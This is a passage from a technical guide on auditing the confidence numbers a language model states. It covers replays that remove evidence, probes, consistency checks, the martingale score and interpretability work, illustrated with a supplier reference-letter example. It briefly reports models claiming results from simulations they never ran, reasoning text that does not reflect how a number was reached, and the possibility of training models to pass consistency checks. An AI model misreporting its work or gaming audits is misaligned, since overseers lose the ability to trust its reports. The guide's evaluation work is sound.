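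A model's reasoning can also mention a problem that has no effect on the number. When Zhang and Stadie supplied two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions, 83% of the written explanations mentioned the conflict. None of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction, and the typical forecast was 1.9 times as large as it had been without the articles. So if the model's reasoning about the supplier mentions that both letters cite the same inspection, the auditor still has to check whether the number reflects that.

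### Reading the model's activations during a replay

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that estimate from the forecaster's internal activations whether its answer is right. Over ten runs on each of 302 questions, the best-calibrated probe design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the forecaster's stated confidence. The forecaster was overconfident at stated confidence above 0.5. For instance, when it stated about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time.

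But the probe was no better than the stated numbers at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758 for the stated confidence. It mostly corrected the level of confidence, which it had learned to do from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. A fairer comparison would use known outcomes to adjust the stated numbers too. The researchers did this on mathematics problems, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, and the adjusted numbers had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

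The probes did better on two general-purpose models that the team hadn't trained. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE was 0.054 with a probe and 0.287 for the stated numbers. For GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.102 against 0.255, and the AUROC also rose from 0.691 to 0.783. (The section on internal signals covers other probe studies.)

During the replays, the probe's reading often moved with the stated confidence. Across the 1,792 removals and planted articles, the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57 and were in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 removals where the reasoning showed no change, the probe's reading still moved by 0.065 on average, and it moved in the same direction as the stated confidence 78.5% of the time.

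The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which goes too far. They compare its correlation of 0.57 with the 0.22 for the reasoning text, but only the first figure includes the planted articles. The probe and the stated number could also move together by chance. If the probe reads the activations from a run in which the model happened to reason its way to more confidence, both numbers will be high, whatever evidence the auditor removed.

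The written reasoning may contribute only a little to the model's stated confidence. The team made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer at once by inserting an empty reasoning section. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.78 on three sets of questions. On the main set, the immediate answer matched the model's usual answer 67% of the time, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

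An auditor therefore shouldn't treat the reasoning as a record of how the model calculated its 0.80. If answering immediately gives the same average as answering with reasoning on the unchanged file, the auditor can use immediate answers, which cost 50 to 70 times less, and run many more replays.

### Regrouping the same evidence

The layout of a file can change the result even when the evidence stays the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four open models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, 160 words from a single document as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. These were token probabilities for two fixed answers, so stated confidence might react differently.

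Four records also have more headings and separators than one. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with six slots and the same total length in both versions, putting the 160 words in either one slot or four. The effect was still positive in all 16 comparisons but much smaller, between 0.6 and 13.3 points. Four of the 16 differences could have been due to chance.

The next experiment was closer to the supplier case. It used four texts in different styles that all restated one marketing brief, as two letters can restate one inspection. Giving each text its own slot raised the probability by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. The effect also depended on the order of the texts. With four independent sources, using separate slots raised Qwen3-8B's probability by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. An auditor should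 try the letters in both orders before concluding anything from a regrouped file.

Newer models can handle dependent evidence better when the dependence is spelled out. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely reports from the same source were related, so the researchers could calculate the right probability. Grouping the reports by source helped no more when the reports were copies than when their errors were independent.

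The models were also told to count each source only once. This was bad advice when reports from one source had independent errors, because the second and third reports contained new evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 of these cases, and their average squared distance from the right probability rose by 0.044. Applying the rule perfectly would give almost exactly this error, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction raised the error by 0.030 when the errors were independent but lowered it by 0.030 when the reports were exact copies.

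An auditor shouldn't assume that a shared source makes the second document worthless. If the second referee had also visited the supplier's warehouse, the second letter would deserve some weight, and the right confidence would lie between 0.67 and 0.80.

### Comparing the evidence with the number in bits

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) proposes an information budget for the steps in a model's reasoning. The auditor hides the evidence that a step cites and finds the baseline probability without it. The auditor then compares the information needed to get from that baseline to the stated confidence with the information the evidence supplies.

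The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses in bits how far a probability p lies from a baseline b:

D(p, b) = p × log₂(p ÷ b) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − b))

bits required = D(stated confidence, baseline)

bits supplied = D(probability with the evidence, baseline)

If the evidence supplies fewer bits than the stated confidence requires, the step is under budget, meaning that the evidence doesn't justify the confidence. Without the letters, the supplier's baseline is 0.50, so

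required for 0.80: 0.80 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.20 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.28 bits

supplied at 0.67: 0.67 × log₂ 1.33 + 0.33 × log₂ 0.67 = 0.08 bits

The letters supply less than a third of the information that the stated number requires. The error looks larger measured this way than as a gap of 13 percentage points, because the divergence grows faster as the probability moves away from the baseline.

The paper's own worked example contains a mistake. Karim and colleagues say that moving from a baseline of 0.05 to 0.90 takes about 2.25 nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. Their formula gives

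0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = 2.38 nats, or 3.43 bits

A more serious problem is that the formula ignores direction. Suppose the letters supported only a 0.20 probability of on-time delivery. They would supply 0.28 bits, exactly what a stated confidence of 0.80 requires, so the 0.80 would pass. So the auditor must also check that the evidence and the stated confidence lie on the same side of the baseline.

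When they do, the bits can't change the verdict. The divergence rises steadily as a probability moves away from the baseline, so evidence that supports 0.67 supplies too few bits for 0.80, whatever the baseline is. The auditor could simply compare 0.67 with 0.80. The bits still show what share of the stated confidence the evidence accounts for.

The result then depends on who supplies the 0.67. Karim and colleagues get the probability with the evidence from a separate model, the verifier. If the verifier also counts the inspection twice, it will return 0.80 with the letters and 0.50 without them, and the budget will balance. In the supplier case, the 0.67 comes from an auditor who noticed the date.

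The experiments use a fixed target of 0.75, so they don't test stated confidences either. On a reading-comprehension test with Llama-3.1-8B, 21% of the answers passed. Of those, 83% were right, compared with 62% of the answers that failed. Passing was therefore a good sign, but failing was weak evidence of an error.

### Choosing what replaces the removed text

When an auditor removes a letter from the prompt, either a gap or some replacement text is left in its place. Karim and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's layout and labels, and as far as possible its length, so that only the evidence changes. They usually replace the removed text with the word "REDACTED", but acknowledge that this isn't neutral, because the word indicates to the model that somebody has withheld evidence.

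In the supplier file, each option could mislead the model in a different way. If the auditor deletes the second letter, the model might conclude that the supplier could find only one good referee. In the example, 60% of reliable suppliers and 30% of unreliable ones can produce a glowing letter, so failing to produce one has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.57

With one good letter, the odds would then be 2 × 0.57 = 1.14 to 1, a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.67. If a model had correctly stated 0.67 for the full file, its stated probability would drop by 0.14 when the auditor removed the redundant letter. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the model had counted the inspection twice. A redacted letter could also look suspicious, and a bland letter in its place would be a sign that the supplier couldn't get a better one.

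Karim and colleagues suggest trying several replacements and accepting a result only if it holds for all of them. On the reading test, between 23% and 29% of answers passed with each of four kinds of replacement, and 21% passed with all four. For the supplier, the auditor could also add a sentence saying that the buyer asked for only one reference, which would remove any reason to draw a conclusion from a missing letter. Editing the inspection date avoids most of this problem because both letters stay in the file.

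### What the replays leave open

Removing a piece of evidence shows whether the stated confidence depended on it, but not whether it should have. If the letters rested on two inspections, the right confidence would be 0.80, and removing one letter should lower it to 0.67. But if the model counted one inspection twice, its confidence would drop by the same amount. An auditor can tell these cases apart only by reading the letters and comparing the dates.

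Redundant documents can also hide each other's influence. A model that counts the inspection once states 0.67 with either letter or with both, so removing one at a time makes each look irrelevant, but removing both lowers the number to 0.50. This is likely to be common, because documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for teams of AI agents. If every agent has a clone, removing any one agent changes little, however important its work is.

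The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies to documents. A document's Shapley value is the change it makes when added to the documents before it, averaged over every possible order. If a model counts the inspection once, the first letter adds 0.17 and the second adds nothing, so each letter gets 0.08. If the model counts it twice, the first letter adds 0.17 and the second adds 0.13, so each gets 0.15.

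Calculating Shapley values takes a lot of computation. Ten documents have 1,024 possible selections, so running each selection 20 times would take 20,480 replays. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds that removing one document at a time is less accurate but reasonable when computation is limited. For the supplier file, removing single documents is also the better test of double counting, because a correct model's stated confidence shouldn't change when a redundant letter is removed. A Shapley value averages over many selections, which makes that result harder to see. An auditor with a longer file could remove documents one at a time, then remove whole groups that seem to share a source.

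The auditor can't remove what the model learned in training. Without either letter, the model might still recognize the supplier's name and remember news about its late deliveries. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of AI forecasting agents, includes a version of each task with the question but no documents, which shows what a model predicts from its training alone. If the model states 0.70 for the supplier without any letters, the starting point of 0.50 doesn't describe its reasoning. Replacing the supplier's name with an invented one would help, but the model would still have general beliefs about the industry and the value of reference letters.

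The same study also gives identical sets of documents to several models, which separates how well a model searches from how well it reads. An auditor could give the supplier file to several models to learn whether the double counting is specific to one of them. Replays are also reliable only if the model treats them like the original decision, and it may behave differently if a replay looks like a test.

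## Checking the number where the right answer can be computed

Removing a letter can show that a model's 0.80 depends on it, but the auditor still has to work out what probability the letters support. That was easy in the supplier example because it included likelihood ratios. Real files don't include them, but an auditor can write a test file that does. The prompt might give all the figures from the supplier example and add that both letters rest on one inspection. The right answer is then 0.67, so the auditor can tell that a stated 0.80 is wrong without waiting for outcomes. This takes one answer, or a few to average out the randomness in sampling, whereas telling 0.80 from 0.67 by outcomes took about 61 deliveries.

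The six-report prompts from Shao and colleagues, described in the section on replays, worked this way, and the strongest models calculated almost perfectly. But real files rarely include the reliability of their sources, so a harder test leaves the model to judge it.

### What a stranger's report is worth

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with two urns. A share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of the chips in the blue urn are blue. The model has to estimate the probability that the chips come from the red urn. The game gives it p, the starting odds and the colour of one chip, then another participant's report of the colour of a second chip. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this. It first estimates the participant's reliability and then gives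 its final probability.

If the participant is truthful with probability q, a report of "red" has

likelihood ratio = (p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)) ÷ ((1 − p) × q + p × (1 − q))

The top line adds the probabilities of the two ways to get this report from the red urn, which are a true report of a red chip and a false report of a blue one. The bottom line does the same for the blue urn. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the ratio is 0.62 ÷ 0.38 = 1.63, compared with 2.33 when the model sees the red chip itself. At q = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the report provides no evidence about the urn. At q = 0 the ratio is 0.43, which is evidence for the blue urn, because a report that is always false reveals the chip's color as fully as one that is always true.

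Only the description of the participant varied. Arnold and colleagues used 22 descriptions, such as "another participant", someone left-handed or "a Black male professor". They ran each one 30 times on each of ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, for a total of 6,600 sessions.

Many answers gave a reliability of exactly 0.5, and almost none fell between 0.5 and 0.6. If the models had merely been suspicious, some should have answered 0.55. Arnold and colleagues therefore treat 0.5 as a refusal to judge the participant, which seems right. GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort showed the widest racial gap. It treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions with a Black participant and 9% of sessions with a white one. For one pair of descriptions, a Black and a white elementary-school boy, the figures were 77% and 17%.

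The large gap is mostly specific to one model. Claude Opus 5 never answered 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 0.5 about three quarters of the time for both groups, and GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort did so more often for white participants (47%) than for Black participants (35%).

An audit that compares average trust would have missed most of it. If d is the average reliability in the sessions where the model made a judgement, and π is the share of sessions where it answered 0.5, then

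average reliability = d − π × (d − 0.5)

For Luna this gives:

- Black participants: 0.85 − 0.46 × 0.35 = 0.69
- white participants: 0.81 − 0.09 × 0.31 = 0.78

An auditor who discarded the 0.5 answers as non-answers would compare 0.85 with 0.81 and conclude that the model slightly favours Black participants. An auditor who averaged all the answers would find a gap of 0.09, although the refusals alone lowered the average for Black participants by 0.135 more. For male professors, the two effects cancelled out. Luna ignored the Black professor 27% of the time and the white one 10% of the time, but both received an average reliability of 0.77.

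The same thing can happen when an auditor averages replays. If twenty replays of the supplier file average 0.735, the answers might all be close to that number, or half might be 0.67 and half 0.80. In the second case the model accounts for the shared inspection in only some replays, so the auditor should look at the individual answers as well as their average.

In nine of the ten configurations (all but Haiku 4.5), the final probability followed almost exactly from the reliability the model had stated. The error was in the stated reliability, not the arithmetic. A wrong reliability is also the most likely explanation for the supplier's 0.80.

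A cautious reasoner might defend 0.5 for a complete stranger, since the models had no way of knowing that the participant told the truth 80% of the time. It is much harder to defend giving one stranger 0.5 and another 0.85 on otherwise identical evidence. The experiment shows that Luna's answers can't all be supported, but not which ones are wrong.

The obvious instructions made things worse. After a warning that "Their reports are not always accurate", Luna at low effort ignored 72% of Black participants, up from 34% without it, and 37% of white participants, up from 13%. When the researchers told models to treat the description as irrelevant, the models ignored 63% to 93% of every group, including participants with no description.

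Repeated rounds worked better. In another version, the same participant made twelve reports, and after each one a program scored the model's stated reliability using one minus the Brier score. When the model was also told after each round whether the report was true, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of five configurations. Luna's stated reliability rose from 0.51 to 0.76, close to the true 0.8. The feedback seems to have mattered more than the score. With scoring but no feedback, Luna at low effort ignored 97% to 100% of participants in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. (The section on rewarding honest numbers covers scores used in training.) This remedy wouldn't have helped the buyer with a first order, because the two referees have no such track record.

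### The same number with different weight

With feedback, Luna's estimates followed Laplace's rule of succession. If k of n reports have been true, the rule gives the next one a probability of

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The same rule gives the right answer for a coin of unknown bias, if every bias is equally likely at the start. After one head in two tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. After twenty heads in forty, it is 21 ÷ 42, also 0.5. One more head would raise the first probability to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51, because the second is based on more evidence. You can't see that difference from the 0.5 alone.

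Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this weight in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model some old tosses, added m new ones and asked for an estimate. They varied the share of heads in both sets and fitted a line:

estimate = c + a × (share of heads in old tosses) + S × (share of heads in new tosses)

weight = m × a ÷ S

The weight is the number of new tosses that the old evidence is worth to the model. For a perfect reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64 ÷ 82 and S is 16 ÷ 82, so the weight is 64. If a model gave both sets equal influence, a would equal S, and the 64 old tosses would be worth only 16 new ones.

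The researchers presented the 64 old tosses either as a full list or as a summary of the counts. They also asked in two ways, for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or for the probability that the next toss is heads. Every entry in this table for five of the models should be 64:

| Model | List, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
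| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models weighted 64 tosses as if there were 20 to 53 when the tosses were presented as a list, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The biggest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

These are large errors. Suppose 75% of the old tosses were heads, but only 4 of 16 new tosses are. Ignoring the small effect of the starting assumption, the estimate should fall from 0.75 to 0.65. With a weight of 9 it would fall to 0.43, and with a weight of 151 only to 0.70. Before the new tosses, all three models would have looked equally good.

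Reasoning fixed most of this. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Li and colleagues propose that without reasoning, models keep no count of their evidence and estimate it again from the text each time, which would explain why the form of the text matters so much.

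### Testing how the number moves

A single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, so an audit must also test how the number changes with new evidence. Suppose the buyer's file held delivery records instead of letters. By Laplace's rule, a supplier with 3 on-time deliveries out of 3 gets 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, and a supplier with 39 out of 48 also gets 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80. After one more delivery, which is late, the first drops to 0.67 and the second to 0.78. With a threshold of 0.75, the buyer should now refuse the first supplier and still sign with the second.

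An auditor can test this on one recorded file by adding a late delivery and replaying the decision. This is the reverse of an ablation, which removes evidence. About twenty runs of each version, as in the earlier replays, would be enough to tell the two drops apart. The auditor should add the new evidence in more than one format, because in several of Li and colleagues' models, sixteen new tosses stated as a count moved the estimate about twice as far as the same tosses written out.

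How far confidence should move on new evidence depends on the kind of question. When the question is about an unknown rate, each new case matters less as the record grows. In the urn game, each red chip multiplies the odds by the same factor, however many chips came before it. The supplier's letters work the same way, because the example gives every independent letter a likelihood ratio of 2.

### Checks for a real file

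Most real files have no computable answer, but a model's probabilities must still be consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this idea for cases where nobody can determine the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the two numbers is wrong, though not which one. These checks are therefore suitable for auditing a single decision.

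The simplest check is to ask the model for the probability of the opposite outcome. The model stated a 0.80 probability that the order would arrive on time. Suppose that in a fresh conversation it gives a 0.30 probability that the order will be late. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.10. Someone who sold the model both bets at those prices would collect 1.10 and pay out exactly 1, whether the order was on time or late.

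Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this guaranteed profit into a measure that works for ten different checks. For a probability p and a probability r for the negation, it is

violation = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − r)) + √((1 − p) × r))

They count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the violation for 0.50 and 0.60. The supplier's 0.80 and 0.30 give 0.013 and fail, while 0.80 and 0.25 give 0.004 and pass.

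The next table shows five of the checks. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from prediction markets. The last two columns show how strongly violations correlated with worse Brier scores across the tested forecasters, first on market questions and then on questions made from news articles.

| Check | Rule | Failures | Correlation, markets | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
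| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Same probability for both wordings | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

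The correlations were measured across forecasters, so they don't show that a single number is more credible because it is coherent. Part of the pattern arises because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate.

The conjunction check is easy to apply to the supplier. If the probability of on-time delivery is 0.80 and the probability of undamaged delivery is 0.90, the probability of both must be between 0.70 and 0.80.

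The expected-evidence check is more useful here, because it can bring in the possibility that the model overlooked. The auditor asks how likely it is, given both letters, that they share a source. Suppose the model answers two in three, and gives on-time delivery 0.67 if they do and 0.80 if they don't. Its overall number should then be

0.67 × 2/3 + 0.80 × 1/3 = 0.71

A stated 0.80 would contradict those answers.

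Newer models have improved on some of these checks more than others. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of items, and three of them never did. But the same models put probabilities in the wrong order in 28% to 33% of items that varied a dose. So a model that passes one check gives little reason to expect it will pass another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, large negation errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large rewording errors rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

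The result also depends on whether the auditor asks related questions in one conversation or in separate ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked everything in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 in only one of the 30. A model that can see its earlier answer of 0.80 only has to subtract it from 1 to answer the opposite question, so a pass within one conversation is weak evidence. Separate conversations are a tougher test, but they add sampling noise. If each answer has a standard deviation of 0.08, the total of two answers has a standard deviation of 0.11, so a single total of 1.10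 could easily be chance. Averaging twenty answers to each question would reduce the margin of error to 0.05.

An auditor can also use Bayes' theorem to calculate a probability from the model's other answers and compare it with the stated number, as Atwell and colleagues do. The typical gap in their tests was 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B, so a gap of 0.13 in one case is not unusual for models like these.

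They also found that attributing a prediction to the user instead of a third person multiplied the odds of the predicted outcome by about 1.9 in the small model Llama 3.2 3B, enough to raise a probability of 0.67 to 0.79. In Haiku 4.5 the factor was only 1.07. If the buyer had mentioned a good feeling about the supplier, the auditor should replay the file without that remark.

A failed check doesn't show the auditor what the number should have been. Averaging 0.80 and the 0.70 implied by the negation gives 0.75, which the file doesn't support either. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) argues that adjusting the numbers alone can make a good forecast worse, and that the evidence and reasoning behind each number should guide the correction. In the supplier case, the auditor would therefore go back to the letters.

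Coherent numbers can still be unsupported. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 0.50 to everything passes the negation, rewording and expected-evidence checks. A model that counts the inspection twice can also pass every check in the table, as it could the Bayes check in the section on choosing a standard. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects its answers for consistency. It became more consistent on the checks used to correct it, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. According to studies reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), training can also reduce violations, so a provider who knows the checks could teach a model to pass them.

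### The Martingale Score

Someone who reasons well shouldn't be able to predict which way their own probability will move next. Suppose the buyer's probability is 0.67 and they are about to request a letter from a new, independent referee. A good letter would raise the probability to 0.80, and failing to get one would lower it to 0.53. Both outcomes are equally likely in this example, so the average is still about 0.67. If the buyer expected to end up higher, their probability should already be higher. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

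He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test it with a regression over many questions:

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

The score is β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones as the model reasons. At a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.80 gains 0.06 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.20.

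They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and decisions about accepting scientific papers. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores.

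Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain this, because an error that makes a starting belief too high also makes the following change too low, which pushes the score down. But a writing habit could explain it. If a model opens with a hedged paragraph and ends with a firm conclusion, the ratings will show a growing belief even if its estimate never changed. The score also misses some violations. For example, it would be zero for a model that raised every probability by 0.10 as it reasoned.

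The score can't establish anything about a single decision. A model whose confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.80 while it reads the supplier file may have found good evidence there, which is why He and colleagues define the score over many cases.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works on one question. A model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, where it can see its previous answers. No new evidence arrives, so the average probability of each option should not change. In Llama-3.1-8B it drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. An auditor with access to token probabilities could run the same test on "on time" and "late". Drift would show that the first answer was unstable, but a model could give a stable answer and still be counting the inspection twice.

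### From built cases to the buyer's file

A model's record on built cases is evidence about the 0.80 only if those cases resemble the buyer's file. Suppose the auditor writes 20 files with redundant letters and the model gets all of them right. Its true failure rate on such files could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and it would take 59 passes in a row to bring that limit below 5%. Both figures assume that the buyer's file is like a random draw from the same pool. The auditor can make this more plausible by copying the buyer's file and changing only the facts that determine the answer.

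The copies also need the original settings. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify invented proteins from laboratory measurements, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, all five models were far from the right answer. With reasoning, the three that supported it came close. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly without tools, and models sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini could run code, it performed about as well as the exact calculation. An auditor who tests with reasoning switched on therefore learns little about a 0.80 that the model produced without it.

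A model can answer constructed test cases correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed 86 million short computer programs and calculated the exact probabilities for a program's next output, given a few examples of its output. Models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but 45 of the 46 sets of model probabilities the researchers examined were further from the exact ones than those of a simple rule that picks symbols at random. Ozelim and Zenil caution that this gap doesn't prove that a model reasoned badly, because the models didn't know which starting probabilities the researchers had given the programs.

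The supplier test can go wrong in the same way. If the auditor forgets to state that half of such suppliers deliver on time, a model might reasonably use 70% instead. Counting the evidence from one letter then gives odds of 7/3 × 2, or a probability of 0.82. The auditor wrongly concludes that the model double counted, even though it handled the redundant letter correctly.

Failing a built case is usually stronger evidence about how the model handled the buyer's file than passing one. A model that counts the inspection twice even after the prompt points out the overlap will probably do so when the prompt doesn't mention it. A pass is weaker evidence because the buyer's file didn't point out the overlap, so the model had to notice the date in the second letter. The auditor can test the two skills separately by writing each test file twice, once with a sentence about the shared inspection and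 once with only the matching dates. If the model states 0.67 for the first version and 0.80 for the second, it can do the calculation but misses the overlap when only the dates show it.

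## Comparing the number with the model's internal signals

Most of the tests so far change the model's input and read the number it outputs. An auditor who has the model's weights can also examine its internal signals. If the model stated 0.80 for the supplier while an internal signal was at 0.67, the stated number might be insincere as well as unsupported. But a model has several internal signals, and they often differ from each other as well as from the stated number.

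### Reading and altering a model's internals

Token probabilities are the easiest signal to get, because the model produces them whenever it writes. They depend on wording as well as on truth. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) measures internal confidence as the average probability of the T tokens in an answer:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) ÷ T

Suppose the model answers "on time", giving "on" a probability of 0.60 and then "time" 0.98, for an average of 0.79. But if it also gave "punctually", which means the same thing, a probability of 0.30, the total probability of the two phrases is about 0.89.

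When a question has a few fixed options, researchers can avoid most of this problem by asking the model for a single letter and comparing only the letters' probabilities. They often rescale these probabilities, using other questions with known answers, to better match how often the model is right.

Activations take more work. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, the activations, and later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones. A simple probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

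reading = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights and the constant b so that the readings match something they already know about many examples, such as whether each answer was right.

A good match shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. To find out, researchers alter the activations and watch what happens to the stated number. One common method is steering:

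v = average activations at high confidence − average activations at low confidence

new activations = old activations + α × v

If the stated number rises and falls with α, the direction v affects it.

### Where the stated number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used interventions of this kind on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, where the researchers work. They showed the model a trivia question and its own short answer, followed by a line break and a request for its confidence, which ended in a colon.

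The model might work out its confidence at the colon, after reading the request, or it might do so while processing the answer, then store the result and retrieve it later. Examining the model's internal signals at the line break can distinguish the two, because the model processes text from left to right and at that point has no information that anyone will ask for a rating.

Steering at the line break moved the stated confidence up and down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also moved it, but most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

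In the patching experiment, the researchers first replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials. This removed the information about what the answer was, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest category, even for answers it had rated highly. They then restored the original activations at a single position in a single layer. Doing this at the line break brought back part of the confidence, most at layer 25, but doing it at the next token brought back almost none.

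The swap experiment tested whether the line break stores only the answer, which the model then assesses at the colon. Copying the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts, so the line break must carry some information about confidence itself.

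Finally, the researchers blocked the colon's access to earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed the stated number in up to 21% of cases. Blocking the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the tokens in between. Most of the findings also held in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

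These results supply part of the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing. The stated number depends on an internal state that forms before anyone asks for the number. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But explaining more of the variance in stated confidence doesn't show that the internal state estimates whether the answer is right. Token probabilities were slightly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

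### Standing by an answer and being right

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what the stated number predicts. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". The models had no information about this choice when they gave their ratings. For each signal, Kumaran calculated

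gap = AUROC for standing by the answer − AUROC for being right

Stated confidence had an average gap of +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, while the average gap for token probabilities was indistinguishable from zero.

A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of whether an answer is right. Suppose a model gives four answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and stands by every answer above 0.7. Its confidence predicts which answers it stands by perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers at 0.9 and 0.6 are right, the AUROC for being right is 0.75. The gap is 0.25 because the model acts on its stated confidence, which predicts correctness imperfectly.

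Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. If an answer's token probability would suggest a stated confidence of 0.70 and the model states 0.80, the remainder is +0.10. The same procedure in reverse gives the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence can't predict. These are the median AUROCs for four models that answered without reasoning:

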